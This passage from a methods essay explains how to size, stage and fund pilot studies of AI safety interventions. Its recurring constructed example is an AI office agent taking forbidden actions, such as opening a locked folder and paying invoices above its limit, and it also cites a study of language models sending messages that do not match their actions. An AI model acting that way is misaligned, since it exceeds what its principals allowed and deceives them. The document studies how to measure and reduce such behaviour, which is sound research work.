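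If the smallest reduction worth finding is 10 points, as assumed earlier, the team plans for a fall from 40% to 30%. That takes 354 runs per arm, almost nine times the 40 calculated from the pilot's effect. The larger sample lets the team interpret a negative result, because the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point reduction and a better chance of detecting a larger one.

This plan still uses the pilot's base rate, which is also uncertain, but the error matters much less. The interval for the base rate runs from 20% to 64%, and over that range, detecting a 10-point reduction takes between about 200 and 390 runs per arm, whereas the calculated size in the table above ranged from 22 to 817.

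The team can also use the pilot to budget for the next study. At the pilot's rates, two arms of 354 usable trajectories each would take about 770 started runs, $2,300 in computing and 118 hours of grading if each trajectory is graded once.

Variation between scenarios is harder to estimate from this pilot. The difference between the two arms has a standard deviation of 28 points across the five scenarios. If that figure is right, a study with three runs per arm in each scenario would need about 60 scenarios to detect a 10-point reduction. But a standard deviation estimated from five scenarios is so imprecise that the number needed could be anywhere from about 20 to 500. A pilot with more scenarios and fewer runs of each would have given a better estimate.

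Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, chose their effect size without a pilot. They had 18 language models play simple games in which a model picks an action and sends the other player a message about it, and they counted how often the message did not match the action. They had no strong expectation about effect size, so they planned for 80% power to detect a small-to-medium effect of 0.3 on the scale they used, equivalent to a fall from 40% to about 26%. Their one-sided test required 138 trials per condition, and they ran 144 so that each of 48 ways of ordering the prompt appeared three times.

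In one condition, a reminder in the prompt that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced the mismatches in 8 of the 18 models. Taylor and Bergen took the figure of 0.3 from convention rather than from a judgement about which effects matter, so the study could easily have missed smaller but useful benefits in the other ten.

### How large should a pilot be?

Medical researchers have several rules for the size of a pilot, most of them meant for estimating the standard deviation of a continuous outcome such as blood pressure. The main trial's sample size depends on that standard deviation, which researchers often don't know beforehand.

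The best-known rule is to have at least 12 people per group. The statistician Julious proposed it, arguing that each extra person beyond about 12 adds little precision. Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014) simulated pilots of different sizes in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* and recommended at least 70 people in total. From that size on, adding five people to each group narrows the confidence interval for the standard deviation by less than 10%.

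In *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015) looked for the pilot size that minimises the total number of people in the pilot and the main trial. A small pilot gives an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, so researchers have to enlarge the main trial to be safe. A larger pilot allows a smaller main trial but uses more people itself. In their example, a pilot of 24 people leads to a main trial of 760, or 784 people in all. A pilot of 46 leads to a main trial of 716, or 762 in all. Nearly doubling the pilot saves 22 people, or about 3%.

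| Rule | Size of the pilot | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Julious | 12 per group | Precision gained per extra person |
| Teare and colleagues, continuous outcome | 70 in total | Precision of the standard deviation |
| Teare and colleagues, yes-or-no outcome | 60 to 100 in one group, so at least 120 in total | Precision of one group's rate |
| Whitehead and colleagues | 75, 25, 15 or 10 per group for effects of at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations | Total size of pilot and main trial, at 90% power |

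The rules for continuous outcomes work poorly for counts of misbehaviour. With a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate, so the pilot has to estimate the rate. A dozen runs do this badly. If 5 of 12 runs misbehave, the Wilson interval is 19% to 68%, and if 24 of 60 do, it is 29% to 53%. Researchers can usually pool both groups to estimate a standard deviation, but should not do so to estimate a rate that the treatment may change. Teare and colleagues therefore recommend at least 60 people in each group.

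That number is a reasonable default for medicine, but a team should ask what it would do with the extra precision. When the base rate is near 40%, a pilot with 60 runs in the arm without the intervention narrows the range for the planned size only from 200–390 runs per arm to about 280–390. A larger pilot matters more when the behaviour is rare. If the true rate is 5%, more than half of 12-run arms will show no cases, and a team that sees none can't tell whether its scenarios are usable.

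### When is a separate pilot worth running?

If runs are cheap and software can grade them reliably, a team can test its setup on a couple of dozen runs, as David and Gervais did, then register a plan for the full sample and start. It has little reason to run 45, stop, and plan a new study.

A separate pilot makes more sense when mistakes in the main study would waste a lot of money or time. In the constructed example, computing costs little, but grading takes 118 hours. The graders' kappa of 0.78 showed that the definition of a forbidden action needed work, and finding this out after 45 trajectories is much better than after 708.

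Long tasks can make runs expensive. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars of computing. At $300 per run, a main study of 708 runs would cost about $212,000 and a pilot of 45 runs $13,500. If the intervention is a training method, each independent test requires a new training run, so a pilot with two or three random seeds can reveal a faulty setup before the team pays for ten.

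### Adding runs until the result is significant

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that peeking invalidates ordinary p-values and confidence intervals. The team would be peeking if it skipped the planning and kept adding 15 runs per arm to its pilot until the p-value fell from 0.21 to below 0.05. Each look at the data is another chance to get a significant result by luck, and the team would stop at the first one. With five equally spaced looks, an instruction that has no effect will pass the 0.05 threshold at least once about 14% of the time, and if the team keeps adding runs indefinitely, it will eventually pass.

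Peeking also inflates the estimated effect, because the team stops when the difference happens to be high. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that the inflated estimate then misleads researchers who use it to plan their own studies.

### Sequential plans

A team can look at its results early if it plans the looks in advance and sets a stricter threshold for each. Arviv and colleagues recommend this method, called *group sequential testing*, which medical trials have used for decades. Their version, named after the statistician Pocock, uses the same threshold at every look and makes it strict enough to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. For five looks, the p-value has to fall below about 0.016.

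Under this plan, the constructed main study would need a maximum of about 435 runs per arm, up from 354, to keep 80% power to detect a 10-point reduction. It would include a look at the data after every 87 runs per arm.

- If the instruction halves misbehaviour from 40% to 20%, the study will stop at the first look about 70% of the time, and by the second at least 96% of the time.
- If the instruction does nothing, the study will nearly always run to the end, which takes 81 more runs per arm than the fixed plan.

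A *futility rule* reduces that second drawback. For example, the team could stop at the third look if misbehaviour is no lower with the instruction than without it. This would end about half of the studies of useless instructions, but fewer than 1% of studies where the instruction truly reduces misbehaviour by 10 points.

The plan therefore removes much of the need to rely on the pilot. The team doesn't have to guess whether the effect is 10 points or 27, because the study will end early if the effect is large. But stopping early still exaggerates the effect. At the first look, only a difference of about 17 points or more is significant, so if the true reduction is 10 points, any study that stops then because the instruction appears to work will overstate the reduction by at least two thirds.

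Pocock's method also assumes that observations are independent and that the number of looks is fixed in advance. The team should take its scenarios in random order and add new ones for each look. Otherwise the first 87 runs may all come from a few easy scenarios.

A study can also stop when its estimate is precise enough, whatever the result. Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this rule on nine evaluations, most with 2,000 planned trials. The rule saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and the average score was off by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because it depends on the width of the interval around the estimate and not on which arm is ahead, it is much less biased toward lucky results. A study that planned only 80 runs per arm would save far less, as Pilditch expects for small designs in general.

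When a behaviour appears in fewer than 1% of trials in a safety test, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testing doesn't stop before a rare case has had a chance to appear. A narrow interval from this software is not always reliable, because in one set of simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

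### Internal pilots in practice

An internal pilot, whose data count in the final result, is a compromise between a separate pilot and a full study. The team registers the main study, pauses after the first part to check the progression criteria, and continues if nothing needs to change. During the pause, the team can also correct the sample size without seeing the effect, using only the misbehaviour rate in all arms combined. The plan for 354 runs per arm is based on a combined rate of 35%. If the combined rate is 20%, about 250 runs per arm are enough to detect a 10-point reduction.

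In medicine, these checks rarely stop a trial. *A review of current practice in the design and assessment* (Rosala-Hallas, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) examined 57 publicly funded British trials with internal pilots. Fifty-six continued to the main trial, and the decision on the other was still pending. Fourteen of the 56 had not met their criteria. Some of these had a second review or adopted a recovery plan, but four had no record of any action. In 21 of the 57 trials, the current protocol did not state the criteria.

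Rosala-Hallas and colleagues find the high continuation rate reassuring, because researchers choose an internal pilot when they already expect the trial to work. That is plausible, but a trial that has staff, funding and patients is also hard to stop. The pilots had some practical use, since 14 trials changed their design afterwards, mostly to improve recruitment.

Alignment researchers face less pressure than clinical researchers to continue a study once it has started, because stopping a batch of runs doesn't let down any patients. The greater risk is that they change the study too much after the pilot. If a team rewrites the safety instruction or the scoring rule after the first 50 runs, its internal pilot becomes an external one, and those runs no longer count toward the main study's sample.

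## How should a funder read a pilot of a safety intervention?

A funder reading the constructed pilot might be deciding whether to pay for a larger test of the safety instruction, pay a team to develop it, or support its use in a real product. The same 45 trajectories can be enough to justify a larger test and far too few to justify real use, because the consequences of a mistake are very different.

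| Decision | What a mistake costs | Evidence the funder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a larger test | The price of the test | The test is feasible and the instruction has some chance of working |
| Pay to develop the instruction | Months of work on something useless | A larger test, with new scenarios, finds an effect big enough to matter |
| Rely on it in a product | Harm to users, if other safeguards have gone | Tests on the model and tasks in question, then monitoring in real use |

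This order usually makes sense for a prompt, which costs little to test. But a training method may need months of development before anyone can test it on a full-sized model, so the funder has to take more of the risk at the start.

### How far a favourable result moves the odds

Suppose that 10% of instructions like this one cut misbehaviour from 40% to 20% and the other 90% do nothing. With 15 runs per arm, a pilot will show less misbehaviour with the instruction 85% of the time if it works and 43% of the time if it doesn't. If all a funder knows is that the result was favourable, the chance that the instruction works is

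$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90 \times 0.43} \approx 0.18$$

The odds that the instruction works have roughly doubled, from 1:9 to about 1:4.5, but it is still probably useless. The final probability also depends heavily on the starting one, which is invented here. A funder who starts at 2% ends at 4%, and one who starts at 30% ends at 46%.

The counts contain more information than the direction of the difference alone. A difference of exactly four trajectories is three times as likely if the instruction works as if it does nothing, which raises the chance that it works to 25%. Using both counts, six and two, raises that chance to about a third, if the funder had no idea of the base rate beforehand and considers only two possibilities: the instruction halves misbehaviour or has no effect. All these figures assume independent runs and correct grades.

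These figures also assume that the team tested only one wording. Suppose it tried five, each against its own baseline, and reports only that the best one beat its baseline. Suppose also that the wordings all express the same idea, so either all of them work or none does. The team would then get this result almost every time if the idea works and 94% of the time if it doesn't, so the result raises the chance that the idea works only from 10% to 11%.

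### What a larger study is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a decision will turn out, on average, if the person making it learns something first. To calculate it, the funder has to put a price on each outcome. Take these invented figures:

- Using an instruction that halves misbehaviour is worth $300,000.
- Using a useless one loses $300,000, because it interrupts work and the developer drops another safeguard in the belief that the instruction has replaced it.
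- A main study with 354 runs per arm costs $20,000, including computing, grading and staff time.

A study of that size will almost certainly detect a fall from 40% to 20%, and a useless instruction will appear to work 2.5% of the time. If the instruction has an 18% chance of working, the funder's options compare as follows.

| Choice | Calculation (thousands of dollars) | Average result |
|---|---|---|
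| Drop the instruction | – | 0 |
| Adopt it now | 0.18 × 300 − 0.82 × 300 | −$192,000 |
| Run the study and adopt only if it succeeds | 0.18 × 300 − 0.82 × 0.025 × 300 − 20 | +$28,000 |

Adopting the instruction breaks even at a 50% chance that it works, but the study breaks even at about 9%. A weak pilot can therefore justify a study without coming close to justifying adoption. If the funder uses the full counts and puts the chance at a third, adoption would still lose about $100,000 on average, while the study would gain about $75,000.

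The funder should spend at most $54,000 on the study, though. The instruction has an 18% chance of working, so even a study that was always right would be worth only 18% of the $300,000 benefit. If each run cost $300, as some long agent tasks might, the main study would cost more than $200,000 and the funder should refuse. The $54,000 limit also applies to developing the instruction before the study. A team that asks for $100,000 to build it into a product should wait, because a significant result would raise the chance that the instruction works from 18% to about 90%.

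That 90% chance applies to situations like those in the study. If only half the instructions that work in such studies also work in real use, the chance that this one does falls to 45%, and adopting it would again lose money on average. The funder would therefore need a limited trial in a real product before relying on the instruction. It should pay for the main study only if such a trial could follow at a reasonable price.

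Some AI safety funders reason in a similar way. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says the fund will support work with a high risk of failure if success could be very valuable. It also lists the value of information among the fund's considerations.

### Funders with separate schemes for pilots

Medical funders often keep money for pilots apart from money for full trials. England's largest funder of health research, the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), has a programme called Research for Patient Benefit that accepts pilot and feasibility studies. The NIHR has adopted Eldridge and colleagues' definitions of these terms. *Methodological review of the design, objectives and sample size* (Chan, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's grants are usually £300,000 or less and that a committee reviews each application in two stages.

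Between 2017 and 2019, the programme received 269 applications for randomised feasibility studies and invited 110 of them (41%) to the second stage. It is less clear what distinguished those 110. Chan and colleagues plan to compare the sample sizes, aims and committee feedback in 100 applications that applicants agreed to share. Of these, 53 reached the second stage, so the sample will somewhat overrepresent successful applicants.

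J-PAL, a research centre at MIT that funds randomised evaluations of social programmes, offers up to $75,000 for a pilot through its governance initiative. Under the initiative's *Proposal Guidelines*, applicants must explain what the pilot will teach them and how it differs from the later study. They must also show real uncertainty about the programme, with reasons to think it promising and reasons to doubt it. Anyone who wants to measure a programme's impact by randomisation has to apply for a full trial instead, so a team can't use a pilot grant to run a small, underpowered trial.

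This rule would not suit every test of an AI agent, since randomising a few dozen runs costs almost nothing. But requiring a team to say what it expects to learn from the pilot would suit any of them. If the team in the constructed example said it would learn "whether the instruction works", the funder could point out that 45 runs will not show that.

Funders also need a check on feasibility besides the researchers' own opinion. Mellor, Dutton and Hopewell (2023), in *Determining external randomised pilot trial feasibility in preparation for a definitive trial*, surveyed researchers who had published medical pilots. Of the 89 whose pilots had finished, 90% said that a full trial was feasible, though nearly half of those wanted to change the design. Among the 55 who had set progression criteria, 48 called a full trial feasible but only 26 had met all their criteria. Only 36% of the researchers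 contacted replied, and those with failed pilots may have been less willing to answer. Even so, if almost every applicant says a full trial is feasible, that can't help a funder choose between them.

### Do reviewers prefer significant results?

A funder may also rely on expert reviewers, and a pilot's result can sway them. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues, citing two experiments, write that scientific reviewers favour statistically significant findings.

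*Metascience on Peer Review* (Elson, Huff and Utz, 2020) tested reviewers at a psychology conference by placing an invented abstract among the real submissions. Each of 127 reviewers received one of two versions, which differed only in whether the main result was significant. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, reports that the significant version scored about 1 point higher on a 10-point scale (p = 0.039). The researchers called this a small bias that probably did not affect which papers the conference accepted. The abstracts had at most 300 words, so reviewers had little besides the result to judge. On the other hand, this community was unusually aware of publication bias, which may have made the effect smaller than elsewhere.

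The other experiment, which von Klinggraeff and colleagues published in 2023, dealt with pilots directly. Scientists rated pilots with statistically significant results as more likely to lead to meaningful results in a full study and more worth testing further. Some preference for these pilots is reasonable, because a significant result makes a real effect more likely, but it is harder to tell whether reviewers give significance too much weight.

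An experiment with medical journals suggests that a positive result can distort judgements it should not affect. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers each read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often and scored its methods higher, although the methods were identical. They also found more errors in the version that reported no difference.

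Other evidence points to a smaller problem. In *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, a 2026 psychology study, students and academics rated descriptions of invented papers. Statistical significance did not affect their quality ratings, and a larger sample raised them slightly. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (2023) found that reviewers of real journal submissions made more favourable recommendations when results were significant. But peer review as a whole hardly changed the distribution of results, because the submissions already contained an excess of significant ones. Authors may therefore do much of the selecting before submission.

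These studies mostly concern journals and conferences, and a grant panel may behave differently. A simple precaution is to have reviewers score the pilot's design before they see its results. If the reviewers in the medical experiment had scored the methods before reading the outcome, their scores could not have differed systematically.

### What AI safety funders ask for

Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, issued a *Request for Proposals* on testing AI capabilities that closed in April 2025. The funder asked for tests that measure what they claim to measure, so that a high score would go with strong performance in the real world. It also asked applicants to follow good scientific practice and to document the model, the prompts and the software around them. The criteria did not require a minimum sample size or pilot data.

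Applicants first spent about an hour on a short expression of interest, and successful ones then spent two to six hours on a full proposal. If that also succeeded, a grantmaker investigated further, and the applicant could still change the plan. These stages save effort for people with weak proposals, but they all come before the grant and don't release money in steps as results come in.

Some funders give computing instead of money. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The company wants to know which effects of fine-tuning are robust and which are quirks of one set-up. It names attacks that the developers did not train against as a key test of methods that protect a model's safeguards from tampering, and it says that negative results can be useful. Credits of this size would easily cover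 the computing for the constructed main study, but not the grading.

In 2026, an applicant on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, asked for up to $50,000, mainly to repeat an initial finding. The applicant had put AI agents in charge of simulated worlds and compared each world with an identical one without an agent. Worlds classified in advance as fragile ended up worse off in 17.4% of runs, compared with 3.5% for stable worlds. The applicant had already committed to an analysis plan for the repeat, written a rule for downgrading findings that don't hold up, and promised to publish a null result.

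This is a good way to ask for money after a first result, because the applicant treats the finding as something that still needs testing. The applicant keeps the simulated worlds and the program that generates them secret so that developers can't train on them. This precaution is sensible, but it is also a weakness, because a donor can't easily check whether the worlds favour the finding. The budget includes about $10,000 for an outside audit of the data, and the auditor could also check the worlds.

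Some applicants have criticised AI safety funders for judging grants informally. They say funders rarely publish scoring rules or explain rejections in useful detail, which leaves room for personal preference. Grantmakers have replied that nobody can reliably calculate the cost-effectiveness of such projects, so they have to rely on judgement. They also worry that applicants would chase fixed targets instead of the real goal. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, has said that a staff shortage limited its technical safety research grants, but also that it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

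Each side has a point. According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), many studies have found that reviewers on grant panels agree with each other only weakly. But a funder's judgement about a pilot is easier to check than one about a paper on AI policy. Before paying for a main study, the funder can write down the chance that it will find a reduction of at least 10 points. After a few dozen grants, the funder can see whether about 18% of the projects given an 18% chance succeeded. These records would also replace the invented 10% above with a figure based on experience.

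### The trouble with demanding a positive pilot

If funders pay for a main study only after a favourable pilot, researchers have a reason to produce favourable pilots. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues suggest that the need for compelling preliminary data may lead researchers, knowingly or not, to design pilots that make an intervention look better than it is. Time pressure adds to this incentive. A researcher may have about five years to win outside funding and secure a permanent post, while a pilot takes two to three years and applying for a larger trial takes another two to three. That leaves little time to repeat a pilot or improve the intervention.

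Researchers may not know what reviewers want. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues interviewed obesity researchers, many of whom found reviewers' expectations about significance tests in pilots confusing or impractical. These researchers thought such tests were inappropriate or unimportant in a pilot, and relied on intuition, the direction and size of the effect, and information about how the programme had run.

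The figures from the value-of-information example show how much a funder can lose when applicants adapt to its rule.

| Rule for funding the main study | Average gain per project |
|---|---|
| Fund every project | $3,000 |
| Fund after a favourable pilot; teams test one wording | $13,000 |
| Fund after a favourable pilot; teams test five wordings and report the best | $5,000 |

These gains don't include the cost of the pilots. The direction of a pilot's result is almost worthless to a funder unless the team is open about what it tried. A stricter threshold would not solve this problem. If the funder required at least three fewer misbehaving runs, a team that tried one useless wording would pass 18% of the time, but a team that tried five would pass 62% of the time.

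A funder can keep most of the benefit of a pilot by requiring teams to settle the wording, scenarios and scoring rule before it starts, and to log every run automatically. It should also pay for good pilots with disappointing results, so that an honest team doesn't lose its income when an idea fails.

### Paying in stages

A staged grant includes these conditions in the contract. The funder and the team agree before the first run on what the pilot must show, and the funder releases money for the main study if the pilot shows it. In the constructed example, the grant might provide $5,000 for the pilot and $20,000 for the main study, with a trial in a real product as a possible third stage.

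Bond and colleagues describe similar programme grants in Britain, the United States and Canada, which fund a team from early work to a full trial, with stopping points along the way. Without such a grant, a team has to apply again after each study, and a good project can be turned down for reasons unrelated to its results, such as a change in the funder's priorities or a different review panel. In one case, a pilot showed that researchers could run a randomised trial in secure mental health wards, but nobody funded the main trial. In the survey by Mellor, Dutton and Hopewell, 34 teams had applied for money for a full trial. Funders had approved 21 of them and turned down eight.

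In medicine, programme grants usually go to senior researchers with a strong record, after two or three rounds of applications. A funder of AI experiments can be more generous, because the sums are smaller, and can also move faster. If the pilot meets its criteria, the team could start the main study the same week, before a new model makes the results out of date.

The weak point of staged funding is the decision to stop. Bond and colleagues say that progression criteria should ideally help a trial succeed, not be a tool to end it. That suits problems a team can fix, such as unclear grading rules. But if the funder always finds a reason to continue, and nearly all the British trials with internal pilots did continue, paying in stages protects no money. An outside reviewer with no stake in the project could check the criteria before the funder releases the next payment.

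### Questions for the applicant

If a team has already run its pilot without such an agreement, the funder has to reconstruct what happened, and can do most of this by asking four questions.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why this number of runs? | It was enough to test the set-up and the grading | The team stopped when the result looked good |
| How many variants did you try? | A complete list with counts, including abandoned ones | "Only this one", with no log |
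| Who wrote the scenarios? | People who had not seen the instruction | Its author, while still adjusting the wording |
| What result would have stopped the project? | Thresholds with a date before the first run | None |

The number of runs in a pilot need not come from a formula. The team in the constructed example could justify 45 trajectories by saying that one person can grade that many in a working day. That is a reasonable basis for checking feasibility, but a poor one for a claim about the intervention's effect.

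The answer to the question about variants can change the funder's estimate most. In the example above, the chance was 18% or 11%, depending on that answer.

The hypothetical team would have a poor answer to the question about scenarios, because it wrote the scenarios itself after writing the instruction. The funder could ask for a second set written by someone outside the team and pay for a few dozen more runs.

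A pilot tests whether a project should continue only if some result would have stopped it. Many pilots do not meet this condition. Thabane and colleagues report that most of the pilots submitted to their research ethics board lacked clear feasibility aims, analysis plans and criteria for success.

A funder can check a pilot's final claim with three questions that Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggests to policymakers: what exactly is the claim, what did the researchers test, and do the two match? A test of one wording on one model in five scenarios is too narrow to match the claim "Our instruction makes office agents safer," but it does match "We can run this test, and the first result gives some reason to run a larger one."

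### Can high standards delay action on real risks?

Strict questions about a pilot can delay action while an AI system does harm. Policymakers have argued over the same problem. In November 2024, Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, described a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based" policy. Many of the people calling for it doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety.

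Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect certain risks. They point to the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence delayed regulation and protected industry. A blog version of the paper adds that systematic biases shape the evidence the AI community produces, so a result may be missing only because nobody wanted to look for it.

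Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) emphasize the opposite danger in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argue that good AI policy has to rest on evidence, which is far from guaranteed because policymaking is messy. The two positions overlap, since Casper and colleagues also call evidence irreplaceable and want governments to begin with rules that help people identify and study AI risks, for which they list 15 goals. This supports funding the larger study on the basis of weak evidence, as the calculation above does.

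The objection is stronger for adoption, because a 50% threshold would leave many useful precautions unused. But the threshold was that high only because the developer dropped another safeguard. If the developer keeps all its other safeguards when it adds the instruction, a useless instruction might cost only $30,000 in interrupted work. Adoption then breaks even at 9% instead of 50%, and at 18% it gains nearly $30,000 on average. The developer could add the instruction immediately and run the main study while it is in use, as long as nobody removes a safeguard before the result is in.

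A funder should also separate evidence about the problem from evidence about the remedy. The constructed pilot is weak evidence that the instruction helps, but it proves that the agent can take forbidden actions. The developer can respond to that without a larger study by removing the agent's access to the locked folder, or by having the payment system reject any invoice above the agent's limit. Neither measure depends on the agent following an instruction.
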